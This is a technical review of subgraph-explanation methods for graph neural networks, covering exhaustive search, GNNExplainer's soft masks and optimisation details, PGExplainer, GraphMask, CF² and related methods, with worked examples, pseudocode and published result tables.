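Verma and colleagues report higher fidelity than SubgraphX on MUTAG at every budget and on BA-2motifs at the larger ones. They also report shorter run times when the budget is small. They describe the advantage on a third dataset, of proteins, as only suggestive. As with a size penalty, optimising the weighted sum cannot find some Pareto-optimal subgraphs. The interpretability term depends on the GNN only through the predicted class, so a heavy weight on it could produce a recognisable nitro group even if the model had relied on something else.

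### When direct search is the better choice

Direct search works best for a few predictions on small graphs. A molecule with 30 bonds has 768,212 subsets of at most six bonds. At 1,000 model runs per second, checking them all takes 13 minutes and is certain to find the best one, however the bonds interact. That is a reasonable wait for a chemist deciding whether to trust one prediction. At the same 13 minutes per molecule, searching all 4,337 molecules in the larger MUTAG dataset would take over five weeks.

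Search also suits models that the user can query but not inspect, since Zorro and SubgraphX need only the model's outputs, whereas gradient-based methods need access to its internals. Because a search evaluates actual subgraphs, it can enforce an exact size limit and needs no cut-off on edge weights to decide which edges to keep. For graphs with hundreds of edges, a greedy or beam search is usually the most thorough option that is feasible, and the edges it is most likely to miss are those that matter only in combination. A quick check is to run the search both forwards, adding edges, and backwards, removing them. In the four-edge example, greedy adding finds the best subgraphs of one and three edges, while greedy removal finds the best of three and two.

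## Soft masks and gradient descent

Choosing 10 edges out of 1,000 by greedy search takes 9,955 runs of the model. Using gradients takes much less computation. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every input in one backward pass, which usually takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary run. One run and one backward pass are therefore enough to tell whether the loss would rise or fall if any one of the 1,000 edges counted for slightly more. GNNExplainer repeats this step 100 times by default in PyTorch Geometric, however many edges there are. On a graph of 50 edges, where greedy search needs only 455 runs, this saves little computation.

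Derivatives require variables that can change gradually, but an edge is either present or absent. Gradient methods therefore replace the hard mask with a soft one. In the four-edge example, the formula z = −1 + 2a + 2.2bc − d can also be evaluated when a, b, c and d are fractions.

The derivative measures how a small change in an edge's weight affects the loss, which can be a poor estimate of the effect of deleting the edge. On the whole four-edge graph, the derivative of the loss with respect to a is −0.20, but deleting a raises the loss by 0.49. The model is already confident on the whole graph, so slightly weakening edge a makes little difference.

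He, Rafiey and colleagues identify a case in which the gradient exactly matches the effect of deleting an edge. If the GNN is linear and each edge has a separate weight in each layer, the derivative of the score with respect to one of these weights equals the fall in the score when the edge is deleted from that layer. The equality can fail when an edge has a single weight for all layers, because a message may cross the same edge twice and be multiplied by the square of the weight.

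Ying and colleagues were sceptical of explanations based on a single gradient. They argued that on discrete inputs such as adjacency matrices, a gradient can be very large over only a very small interval. GNNExplainer instead takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

### From a random subgraph to a mask

Ying and colleagues arrive at the soft mask by way of probability. They treat the explanation as a random subgraph, in which edge e is present with probability m_e, independently of the other edges. Statisticians call this independence assumption a mean-field approximation. The probability of drawing a particular subgraph S is

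P(S) = Π m_e over the edges in S × Π (1 − m_e) over the edges left out

The paper prints only the first of these products and takes it over all the edges in the computation graph, which gives the probability that every edge is present. The independence assumption also rules out some useful distributions. For example, no choice of probabilities can produce {a} half of the time and {b, c} the other half.

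The new goal is to choose the probabilities that minimise the expected loss, E[L(S)]. This doesn't change the best achievable loss, because an average over subgraphs cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. But computing the average exactly takes one run for every subgraph, which the method was meant to avoid.

Ying and colleagues therefore run the model once, on the average of the random subgraphs. This average is a fractional adjacency matrix, in which each edge's entry is its probability m_e instead of 1. For example, the entry for an edge P–Q with probability 0.8 is 0.8, while the entry for P–R stays at 0 if no edge joins P and R.

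### The Jensen step

To justify running the model on the average, Ying and colleagues assume that the loss is convex and apply Jensen's inequality. They say that this gives an upper bound on the expected loss. For a convex loss, however, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound:

L(E[S]) ≤ E[L(S)]

The direction of the bound matters because a low upper bound guarantees a low expected loss, whereas a lower bound can be small even when the expected loss is large.

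In the four-edge example with every probability at 0.5, all 16 subgraphs are equally likely. Their average loss is 0.897, while the loss at the average mask is 0.668. The product bc makes the loss in this example non-convex in the mask. The inequality still holds because the loss is a convex function of the score and, when the edges are independent, the average score equals the score at the average mask.

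Even the lower bound can fail in a real GNN. In a two-layer model, a node's own features can travel to a neighbour and back, crossing the same edge twice. Suppose this makes the score −1 + 2m², where m is the edge's mask value. If the edge is present half the time, the expected loss is 0.813, but the loss at m = 0.5 is higher, at 0.974.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity assumption does not hold for neural networks, so Jensen's inequality cannot justify using the average, in either direction. Two weaker reasons remain. First, the two quantities are equal when every mask value is 0 or 1, because the random subgraph is then always the same. The relaxed objective therefore assigns the correct loss to every actual subgraph and can be wrong only when some mask values lie between 0 and 1. Second, Ying and colleagues report that minimising this objective, with extra terms to control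 the mask, often leads to a local minimum with a high-quality explanation.

Even in the four-edge example, a soft mask with intermediate values can have a lower total than any hard mask. With a size weight of 0.6, the best hard mask is {a}, with a total of 0.913. A soft mask with a at 0.92 and the other edges at 0 has a total of 0.911, but it corresponds to no subgraph.

### The algorithm

Gradient steps could push a mask value below 0 or above 1. To prevent this, GNNExplainer stores an unbounded number M_e for each edge and converts it with the sigmoid function, σ(M) = 1/(1 + e^−M). The model then runs on A ⊙ σ(M), where A is the adjacency matrix and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Since A is 0 wherever there is no edge, the mask can weaken existing edges but cannot create new ones.

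The loss is the cross-entropy with the predicted class, which Ying and colleagues substituted for their original mutual-information objective. The size term adds λ times the sum of the mask values, and an entropy term pushes each value towards 0 or 1:

loss = −ln P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M)) + λ Σ m_e + β · mean of H(m_e)

where m_e = σ(M_e) and H(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m)

The version in PyTorch Geometric works as follows, leaving aside node features:

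```
y = the class that the model predicts on the whole graph
M[e] = a random number near 0, for every edge e

repeat 100 times:
    m[e] = sigmoid(M[e]) for every edge e
    run the model with the message along each edge e multiplied by m[e]
    loss = -ln(probability of class y)
    if this is not the first step:
        loss = loss + 0.005 * (sum of m[e]) + 1.0 * (mean of H(m[e]))
    compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every M[e]
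    update every M[e] with the Adam optimiser, step size 0.01

set m[e] = 0 for edges whose derivative was exactly 0 in the first step
return the soft mask m
```

The first step leaves out the size and entropy terms so that the software can detect which edges affect the prediction. An edge outside the computation graph has a derivative of exactly zero, so the software excludes it from both terms in later steps. This test can also exclude an edge inside the computation graph if the ReLU units that its messages reach output zero at the starting mask.

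The function returns a soft mask, so producing a subgraph requires a further step, thresholding, which removes the edges with low values.

PyTorch Geometric stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, each with its own mask value. The two values can differ, so the user may have to combine them before counting edges.

### One step on the four-edge example

Suppose every M starts at 0, which makes every mask value 0.5. The score is then −1 + 1 + 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05, the probability of the predicted class is 0.512 and the loss is 0.668. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is the probability minus 1, or −0.4875. Multiplying this by the derivative of the score with respect to each edge's mask value gives the first column of numbers below. For example, the derivative of the score with respect to b is 2.2c = 1.1, and 1.1 × −0.4875 is −0.536.

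| Edge | Derivative of the loss | With the size term | With respect to M | Mask after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.975 | −0.970 | −0.243 | 0.560 |
| b | −0.536 | −0.531 | −0.133 | 0.533 |
| c | −0.536 | −0.531 | −0.133 | 0.533 |
| d | +0.488 | +0.493 | +0.123 | 0.469 |

The size term adds its weight, 0.005, to every derivative. This hardly matters here, but it would determine the direction of the step for an edge with almost no effect on the prediction. The next column multiplies the derivative by m(1 − m), the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 at the start. The last column shows the mask after an ordinary gradient step of size 1, which subtracts the derivative from M. This step raises the score to 0.277 and lowers the loss to 0.564.

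Edges b and c both gain weight in this step, although neither edge alone improved the score at the start of greedy search. With the soft mask, c is half present, so a small increase in b's mask value raises the score. If every mask value started at 0, the derivatives for b and c would be zero, and gradient descent would never find the pair.

The benefit shrinks as combinations get larger. For a model that responds only to a complete six-edge ring, the product of six mask values replaces bc. When each value is 0.5, the derivative of this product with respect to any one of them is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

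If ordinary gradient descent runs long enough in the four-edge example, the mask values for a, b and c approach 1 and the value for d approaches 0. The result is {a, b, c}, the same subgraph that a complete search finds with this size weight.

### Step sizes

Unlike an ordinary gradient step, Adam, the optimiser that GNNExplainer uses, divides each derivative by a running measure of its size, so every M changes by roughly the step size. With the default step size of 0.01, the first step moves d from 0.5 to 0.4975 and a, b and c all to 0.5025, even though the derivative for a is almost twice as large as those for b and c.

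After 100 steps in the same direction, M changes by about 1, which takes a mask value from 0.5 to about 0.73 or 0.27. These are rough limits, since Adam's steps can exceed the nominal size when derivatives are growing. Ying and colleagues give a smaller step size of 0.001 and between 100 and 300 steps. Taken literally, these settings would leave most mask values within about 0.07 of where they started.

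Published results fit this arithmetic fairly well. DGL, another GNN library, has its own version of GNNExplainer with the same defaults as PyTorch Geometric. In the Cora example in its documentation, the printed feature-mask values lie between 0.26 and 0.30, as they would if M had fallen from about 0 to about −1. The edge values moved further, to between 0.09 and 0.15 or between 0.81 and 0.90. To be sure that GNNExplainer had converged in one of their experiments, He, Rafiey and colleagues raised the step size to 0.5.

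With the default settings, the values in a finished mask depend partly on when the optimiser stopped. A value of 0.73 does not mean that the edge has a 73% probability of belonging in the explanation.

### The entropy term

The entropy H(m) is highest at m = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. With E edges and the default weight of 1, the derivative of the entropy term with respect to one mask value is

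−(1/E) · ln(m/(1 − m)), which is the same as −M/E

This derivative is zero at m = 0.5, so the entropy term would have no effect on the first step in the four-edge example even if the software included it. Above 0.5 the derivative is negative, so gradient descent raises the mask value further, and below 0.5 it is positive, so gradient descent lowers the value. After the first step in the table, the entropy term contributes −0.061 for a, −0.033 for b and c, and +0.031 for d. Each contribution pushes the edge's mask value further in the direction it was already moving.

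He, Rafiey and colleagues conclude that if the combined derivative of the loss and the size term keeps the same sign for every value of the mask, the entropy term only speeds up the movement towards 0 or 1. They assume each edge's mask value starts at 0.5, which is true on average but not for individual edges.

The random starting values of M can matter on small graphs. In PyTorch Geometric, their standard deviation is √(2/N), where N is the number of nodes. For a molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds, this is 0.26, and E is 60 because each bond counts in both directions. For an edge with almost no effect on the prediction, the size term contributes 0.005 to the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask value, and the entropy term contributes −M/60. If M starts above 0.3, the entropy term outweighs the size term and the mask value rises. This happens to about one such edge in eight.

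Adam largely ignores the magnitude of a derivative, so an irrelevant edge of this kind could end up with a higher mask value than a relevant edge that started lower. Running the explainer several times with different random starts would reveal the problem. The problem mostly disappears on large graphs, because the derivative of the entropy term for each edge shrinks as E grows, while that of the size term does not.

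A mask with every value at 1 has zero entropy, just like a mask with every value at 0, so the entropy term does not make explanations smaller by itself. DGL's documentation, however, describes a higher entropy weight as making the mask sparser.

### Where the mask enters the network

The expression A ⊙ σ(M) suggests that the mask changes the adjacency matrix before any other step. In a GNN that sums its messages without normalising them, multiplying the messages by the mask gives the same result. The results differ in a graph convolutional network, which adds a self-loop to every node (an edge from the node to itself) and divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. Masking the adjacency matrix can change those degrees.

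PyTorch Geometric multiplies each message by its mask value just before aggregation (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*). The GCN layer calculates the degrees earlier, before it sends any messages (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv*). Self-loops always have a mask value of 1, so a node never loses its own features.

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) searches for the fewest edge deletions that change a prediction, so a masked edge should behave as if it had been deleted. The method therefore masks the adjacency matrix first, then adds self-loops and recalculates the degrees from the masked graph.

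For a simple comparison, take a graph in which every node has three neighbours and every mask value is 0.5. Each node has a degree of 4 including its self-loop, or 2.5 if the degrees are recalculated. One layer then gives these weights:

| | Each neighbour | The node itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| Mask on messages | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| Mask on adjacency matrix | 0.200 | 0.400 | 1.000 |

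Masking the messages weakens the total input to the node, while masking the adjacency matrix shifts weight from the neighbours to the node itself. Lucic and colleagues round their mask to 0 or 1 before running the model, so their method would not produce these half-weights. But Di Mauro and colleagues compared deleting edges with silencing them, and found the same kind of difference when edges disappear completely.

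DGL leaves the choice to the user. It passes the mask to the model as edge weights, and the user's code has to multiply the messages by them. Two people who explain the same architecture with DGL could therefore be optimising different objectives.

When every mask value is 1, the masked network should reproduce the original output exactly. Otherwise the explainer is working with a different function from the one that made the prediction. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) proves this property for StrGNN, a model that detects suspicious links in a graph that changes over time. StrGNN uses the surroundings of a link in several successive snapshots of the graph. The explainer puts one mask on the messages within each snapshot and another on the snapshots themselves.

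They also checked the property on a dataset of 59,835 messages among 1,899 users. The AUC for detecting anomalous links was 0.8749834853 with and without the explanation layer, and no score differed by more than about 0.0000001, which is rounding error.

Nekka and colleagues attribute the exact match to calculating the degrees on the unmasked graph, but this is not strictly necessary. A mask of all ones leaves the adjacency matrix unchanged, so recalculating the degrees gives the same values, and Lucic and colleagues' design also passes the test. The test is useful for catching programming errors, such as a mask that accidentally weakens the self-loops. It cannot show which design is better, because the two differ only when some mask values are below 1. For the test, the user should set the mask values to 1 directly, since the sigmoid never quite reaches 1.

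The same paper compares repeated gradient steps with a single gradient. Optimising a separate mask for each flagged link took 178 milliseconds, while multiplying one gradient by the input took 1.8. Keeping only the explanation lowered the probability by 56% of the largest possible drop with the optimised masks and by 66% with the single gradient. Removing the explanation lowered it by almost the same amount with both methods, about 34% of the largest drop. The single gradient was much better than random at identifying the most important snapshot, but the optimised masks were worse than random. These results come from one model and one dataset.

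### Masking features

GNNExplainer can learn a second mask, F, over node features alongside the edge mask. F has one value per feature, shared by all nodes. The simplest way to apply F is to multiply each feature by its mask value, but this fails when a feature matters because it is zero, because the product is still zero.

Ying and colleagues therefore replace a masked feature with a random value Z, drawn from the values that the feature takes in the data:

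X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

Here X_S contains the original features. A mask value of 1 keeps the original feature, and a value of 0 replaces it with the random one. PyTorch Geometric and DGL only multiply the features by the mask, so they still have the problem this formula was designed to solve.

Adam's equal-sized steps may also explain why Funke and colleagues found GNNExplainer's feature masks on Cora so uninformative. When most features have little effect on the prediction, the size term lowers all their mask values at about the same rate, as in DGL's Cora example.

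### The original experiments

Ying and colleagues evaluated GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and BA-Community, which joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds node features. They compared it with two baselines, Grad and Att. Grad uses the gradient of the GNN's loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. Att uses the attention weights from a graph attention network, averaged over its layers. Because Att needs a model with attention, they trained a separate one for it, so Att explained a different model than GNNExplainer and Grad did.

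For each method, they used the edge scores to predict which edges belonged to the planted motif. Ying and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Dataset | Att | Grad | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| BA-Community | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 |

The GNNExplainer paper reports an average relative improvement of 17.1%, and up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. The 43.0% compares GNNExplainer's 0.875 with Att's 0.612; the relative gain over Grad on the same dataset is 31%. The 17.1% matches the average of all eight relative gains, four over each baseline. In absolute terms, GNNExplainer beat Grad by 0.043 on both BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, 0.086 on BA-Community and 0.208 on Tree-Grid, so most of its advantage over a single gradient came from Tree-Grid.

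The paper also shows individual explanations. In molecules, GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and the NO₂ and NH₂ groups. In Reddit question-and-answer threads, it highlighted two or three users who each replied to many others, which the paper interprets as experts answering questions. These examples are suggestive, but they have no measured score.

In 2019 these results were good evidence that optimising a mask could recover planted motifs better than the available alternatives. They have held up less well as evidence that mask optimisation generally beats simple gradients. He, Rafiey and colleagues cite a later comparison in which plain gradients were consistently a strong baseline and often outperformed more sophisticated methods. Their own analysis suggests that this is partly because GNNExplainer's masks largely follow the signs of the edge gradients.

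## Sampled masks, shared explainers and explicit constraints

GNNExplainer optimises a separate soft mask for every prediction, runs the model on that single average mask, and penalises the mask's size with a fixed weight. Several later methods change one or more of these choices.

### Drawing the mask at random

PGExplainer, the method of Luo and colleagues, draws several random masks, runs the model on each and averages the losses. Drawing a plain 0 or 1 for each edge would give gradient descent nothing to work with, because a slightly higher probability usually leaves the draw unchanged. PGExplainer therefore draws each mask value from the binary concrete distribution:

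m = σ((ln ε − ln(1 − ε) + ω) / T)

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, ω is the edge's score and T is the temperature. For any given ε, m is a smooth function of ω, so backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with the score.

The mask value exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(ω) at every temperature. The temperature controls how close the values come to 0 or 1. For an edge with a score of 1, for which σ(ω) is 0.73, three draws of ε give:

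| Temperature | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the temperature T approaches 0, the draws become hard masks that keep the edge with probability σ(ω). But the derivative then vanishes for almost every draw, which makes training difficult. In the published experiments, T fell only from 5 to 2. At T = 2, about 3% of the draws for this edge exceed 0.9. Unless the scores are large, the model still runs on fractional edge weights during training, so sampling only partly reduces the mismatch between soft masks and real subgraphs.

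PGExplainer also changes the performance penalty slightly, using the cross-entropy with all of the model's original class probabilities where GNNExplainer uses only the predicted class. This cross-entropy equals the KL distance plus a constant, so dropping edge d in the four-edge example counts as a loss.

### One explainer for all inputs

In PGExplainer, a small neural network computes the score of each edge from the GNN's own node representations:

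ω = network(h_i, h_j) for graph classification

ω = network(h_i, h_j, h_v) when the prediction is for node v

The h's are the representations after the GNN's last layer. The second form includes v because an edge can matter for one node's label and not for another's. Training adjusts the small network to lower the total loss over many predictions. Explaining a new prediction then takes one run of the GNN and one pass of the small network over the edges. PGExplainer returns the highest-scoring edges as the subgraph.

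Luo and colleagues compared the two methods by how well their scores separate motif edges from other edges, and by the time needed to explain one new prediction:

| Dataset | AUC, GNNExplainer | AUC, PGExplainer | Milliseconds, GNNExplainer | Milliseconds, PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 651 | 11 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 697 | 24 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 690 | 6 |
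| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 713 | 7 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.926 | 935 | 80 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.873 | 410 | 10 |

PGExplainer was 12 to 108 times faster, not counting the time to train it. Training a shared explainer is therefore worthwhile for explaining thousands of predictions, but not for explaining just one.

The accuracy gains are less certain. GNNExplainer's first four AUCs are identical to the accuracies that Ying and colleagues published, so those rows may compare two different measures. The largest gain, on BA-2motifs, is 24.7% over GNNExplainer but about 20% over a simple gradient method, which scored 0.773. When Huang and colleagues reran PGExplainer, it scored lower than originally reported on five of the six datasets.

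### What a shared explainer cannot express

An edge's score depends only on the representations of a few nodes, and in an L-layer GNN each representation depends only on the part of the graph within L steps of its node. Huang and colleagues call an explainer with this restriction local, and prove that local explainers are not optimal when several motifs can each produce the same label.

Suppose either a nitro group or an amino group is enough for the prediction "mutagenic". The smallest adequate explanation contains whichever group is present, or just one of them if both are present. If the groups are more than L steps apart, the edges of the amino group get the same scores whether or not the molecule also has a nitro group. PGExplainer must then either always include the amino group, which makes some explanations larger than necessary, or always leave it out, which leaves some predictions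 unexplained.

Keeping only the top K edges reduces the problem, because it compares scores across the whole graph. If nitro edges always score higher than amino edges, they fill the budget whenever both are present. But two nitro groups with identical surroundings have identical scores, so a budget of two edges might return one edge from each group.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, K-FactExplainer, trains k scoring networks and another network that takes the whole graph as input and sets the weight of each of the k. On MUTAG it raised the AUC from 0.843 to 0.915. Locality probably does not explain all of this gain. By their theory, two networks should be enough for two motifs, but the AUC was 0.801 with two, 0.895 with three and 0.915 with ten.

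They also attribute the problem to the GNN's representations, which can lose information that the explainer needs. Results on BA-Community support this second explanation. Going from one scoring network to 60 raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.952 when each representation had 20 numbers, but only from 0.893 to 0.897 when each had 80.

### Gates that close completely

A binary concrete value is never exactly 0, so a "dropped" edge still passes a faint message, and later layers can amplify it. GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, uses the hard concrete distribution instead. It takes a binary concrete draw s, stretches it to a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, and clips the result:

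g = min(1, max(0, l + s(r − l))), where l is below 0 and r is above 1

The paper prints this formula with l and r swapped, which would close the gates that should open. GraphMask has one gate g for every edge in every layer, so its explanations also show in which layers an edge matters.

For example, with l = −0.1, r = 1.1 and the paper's temperature of 1/3, a gate with a score of 0 is fully closed in 31% of draws, fully open in 31% and partly open in the rest. A gate with a score of 2 is fully closed in 6% and fully open in 77%. GraphMask adds 2 to every score so that training begins with the gates mostly open, which the paper describes as essential for learning.

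The probability that a gate is not fully closed has a simple formula:

P(g > 0) = σ(ω − T ln(−l/r))

The probability that a gate is open is a smooth function of its score, so gradient descent can lower it directly. GraphMask's size function sums these probabilities over all edges and layers, which gives the expected number of open gates. Unlike a sum of mask values, it counts a gate at 0.1 the same as a gate at 0.9, because both are open.

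GraphMask also fills the gap that a closed gate leaves. If m is the original message, the node receives

g · m + (1 − g) · b

where b is a replacement message that GraphMask learns for each layer. This keeps the number of messages unchanged, but b can take over part of the model's work. In BA-2motifs every node has the same features, so in a GNN that adds up unweighted messages, all first-layer messages are identical. If b equals that message, every first-layer gate can close without any change in the output, although the model uses those messages to count neighbours.

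### Enforcing a limit on lost performance

GraphMask minimises size while keeping the distance D between the two outputs within a tolerance τ. A multiplier μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, turns this into a single objective:

maximise over μ ≥ 0, minimise over the gates and b: Σ [expected open gates + μ(D − τ)]

The sum runs over all graphs in the dataset. Training alternates between the two sides:

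```
repeat for each batch of graphs:
    run the original model; record node representations and messages
    compute a score for every edge in every layer, and draw the gates
    run the model again with the gated messages
    D = distance between the two outputs
    cost = expected number of open gates + mu * (D - tolerance)
    adjust the gate network and the replacement messages to lower the cost
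    raise mu if D is above the tolerance, lower it if D is below (never under 0)
```

Schlichtkrull and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.03 for all tasks. They needed separate optimisers for μ and the gate network, with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.0001 respectively. They introduced the gates one layer at a time, from the top layer down.

The whole dataset shares one multiplier, so the limit applies to the average prediction, and an individual explanation can exceed it. Running the model on a particular explanation before relying on it will show whether it does.

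### Why GraphMask shares its gate network

GraphMask's gate network computes each score at a layer from that layer's representations of the two nodes and the message between them. It does not use later layers or the final prediction. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose this design to avoid what they call hindsight bias, where a search that uses the prediction can find a tiny subgraph that reproduces it even though the model relied on much more of the graph.

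The test uses star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges. Given two colours, x and y, the model predicts whether there are more x edges than y edges, and it is always right. To do this it must count every edge of both colours, so those edges are the correct explanation. But when there are more x edges, a single x edge gives the same prediction, and when there are not, an empty graph does.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
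|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest subgraph | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, separate gates for each prediction | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared gate network | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Integrated gradients sums gradients as the edges go from absent to present. The first row matters most, because exhaustive search solves the size-constrained problem exactly but still misses five-sixths of the relevant edges. The problem is the objective, so a better solver would not help. The shared network does well because it cannot reach the optimum. It cannot determine whether another x edge will be kept, so it has to keep them all.

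Huang and colleagues treat a similar inability as a defect because they judge explainers by the size-constrained objective. The right view depends on whether the user wants a small subgraph that suffices or all the edges the model used. PGExplainer shares its network across predictions, but that network takes the representations from the GNN's last layer as input, so it has more information about the outcome than GraphMask allows.

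GraphMask also worked on real models, including a three-layer GNN that answers questions by linking mentions of people and things across documents. GraphMask kept 27% of this model's edges, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Dropping a random quarter of the kept edges lowered it further, to 55.2%, so most of them were probably needed. About half of the edges kept by the shared explainer were in the bottom layer. When each prediction had its own gates instead, 91% of the kept edges were in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom one. Removing the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26 points and removing the top layer lowered it by 7, which favours the shared explainer.

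### Keeping and flipping as constraints

CF², the method of Tan and colleagues, goes back to one soft mask per prediction. Its two conditions, that the explanation keeps the predicted label by itself and that removing it changes the label, have no useful gradient. CF² therefore replaces each with a hinge term, which is zero once the condition holds by a margin of 0.5. Let P be the probability of the predicted class and Q the highest probability among the other classes:

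L_keep = max(0, 0.5 + Q(S) − P(S))

L_flip = max(0, 0.5 + P(G without S) − Q(G without S))

minimise Σ m + λ[α L_keep + (1 − α) L_flip]

Here Σ m is the sum of all edge and feature mask values, and α is 0.6. After the optimisation, CF² keeps the edges and features whose mask values are above 0.5.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence increases, whereas a hinge term is zero once the margin is reached. With two classes, a margin of 0.5 requires the predicted class to have a probability of at least 0.75 on S and at most 0.25 without it. In the four-edge example, {a, b} meets the exact conditions, but its probability is 0.731, just below the required 0.75. The smallest subgraph that satisfies both hinge terms is {a, b, c}.

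Among hard masks, {a, b} has the lower total when the weight λ is below about 44, and {a, b, c} does when λ is above that. The published settings range from 20 to 1,000, so they fall on both sides of this threshold. Above the threshold, raising λ further doesn't change the answer, so a large λ makes the hinge terms behave like true constraints, at least for hard masks.

In practice the explanations often break the constraints. Tan and colleagues report how many explanations keep the label by themselves and how many change it when removed:

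| Dataset | CF²: keeps (%) | CF²: changes (%) | GNNExplainer: keeps (%) | GNNExplainer: changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 68.2 | 76.7 | 45.6 | 72.2 |
| Tree-Cycles | 81.9 | 100.0 | 59.7 | 100.0 |
| MUTAG subset | 100.0 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 71.8 |
| NCI1 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 62.2 | 92.1 |

On NCI1, more than a third of CF²'s explanations do not keep the label, possibly because the soft mask satisfied the hinge terms but the hard mask did not.

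CF² still scores higher than GNNExplainer throughout, but CF² optimises what these scores measure, while GNNExplainer's objective does not include necessity. Comparing the explanations with planted motifs is a more independent test. CF²'s F1 score was 66.6% against GNNExplainer's 60.1% on BA-Shapes, 75.7% against 68.1% on Tree-Cycles, and 72.6% against 68.9% on the MUTAG subset. Tan and colleagues left out PGExplainer because they believed it needs known motifs, but its objective does not use any.

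### Rounding the mask before each run

Another way to avoid fractional edges is to round the mask to 0 or 1 before every run of the model. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the straight-through estimator ignores the rounding in the backward pass and applies the gradient to the unrounded values. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator in XPlore, which looks for the closest graph with a different prediction.

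The resulting gradients are biased, as De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge, and their convergence proofs cover only the relaxed problem. In the four-edge example, the gradient on the whole graph puts the increase in loss from deleting edge a at 0.20, but the actual increase is 0.49. With a size weight of 0.3, the combined gradient therefore pushes towards removing edge a, although this increases the loss by more than it reduces the size penalty.

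Rounding also removes the credit that b and c each get from the other's presence in a soft mask. If the search starts from the empty graph, both have a gradient of zero.

XPlore partly makes up for this by testing an actual graph at every step and returning the closest one that changed the prediction. It found such a graph for 67.6% of the molecules in the small version of MUTAG, compared with 10.1% for CF-GNNExplainer. Its success rate was the highest or tied for highest on 17 of 18 datasets.

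These results are weak evidence about straight-through gradients, however, because CF-GNNExplainer also rounds its mask. XPlore can also add edges and change features, and on MUTAG allowing it to add edges was alone enough to raise the success rate to 45.7%. A graph with added edges is no longer a subgraph of the input, so XPlore solves a broader problem than GNNExplainer does.

### Using soft scores only for the order

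*RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) relies even less on the soft mask. It also looks for deletions that change a prediction, in graphs with several types of edge, such as co-authorship and citation. The edge-level version first optimises a soft mask with a hinge term, then uses the mask values only to rank the edges. It deletes edges in batches, runs the real model after each batch and keeps the best stopping point. Finally, it restores edges one at a time wherever doing so preserves the changed predictions.

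The full version of RACE starts by deleting whole edge types. It tries all 2^K combinations of K types, which took about ten seconds for ten types. If a combination changes the prediction, RACE restores the deleted edges one by one, in an order set by gradients, until no single edge can be restored without undoing the change. If no combination changes the prediction, RACE reports that and falls back on an edge-level explanation.

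This final check does not guarantee the smallest set of deletions. Suppose deleting edges a and b together changes the prediction, and so does deleting edge c alone. The procedure can end with {a, b} even though {c} is smaller, because restoring either a or b undoes the change. Yao and Zhao compared the procedure with exhaustive search on 120 small artificial cases, of which 107 had a solution. The procedure found a set of the minimum size in 102 of those 107 cases and a set one edge larger in the other five.

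On real data, RACE changed slightly more predictions than a version of CF² adapted to typed edges:

| Dataset | Predictions changed, RACE (%) | Predictions changed, CF² (%) | Edges deleted, RACE (%) | Edges deleted, CF² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 22.4 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| Cora, with an added edge type | 48.4 | 45.8 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| ogbn-mag | 18.2 | 16.8 | 40.7 | 43.4 |

The higher success rate came from searching over edge types. Checking the real model does not explain it by itself, because the edge-level version also does this and changed no more predictions than CF² on any of the three datasets. Checking the model does ensure that each reported change of label is real. The full procedure took 1.5 to 6 minutes per run, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for the soft-mask methods, and the restoration check finished for only 35 to 83% of the successful explanations.

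### How the methods control size

| Method | What it optimises | How it holds size down | Does it meet a budget exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | A shared scoring network, on sampled soft masks | Size weight | Only by keeping the top K edges afterwards |
| GraphMask | A shared gate network and replacement messages | Minimises expected open gates under a limit on average loss | No |
| CF² | One soft mask per prediction, with two hinge terms | Sum of mask values | No; the 0.5 cut-off sets the size |
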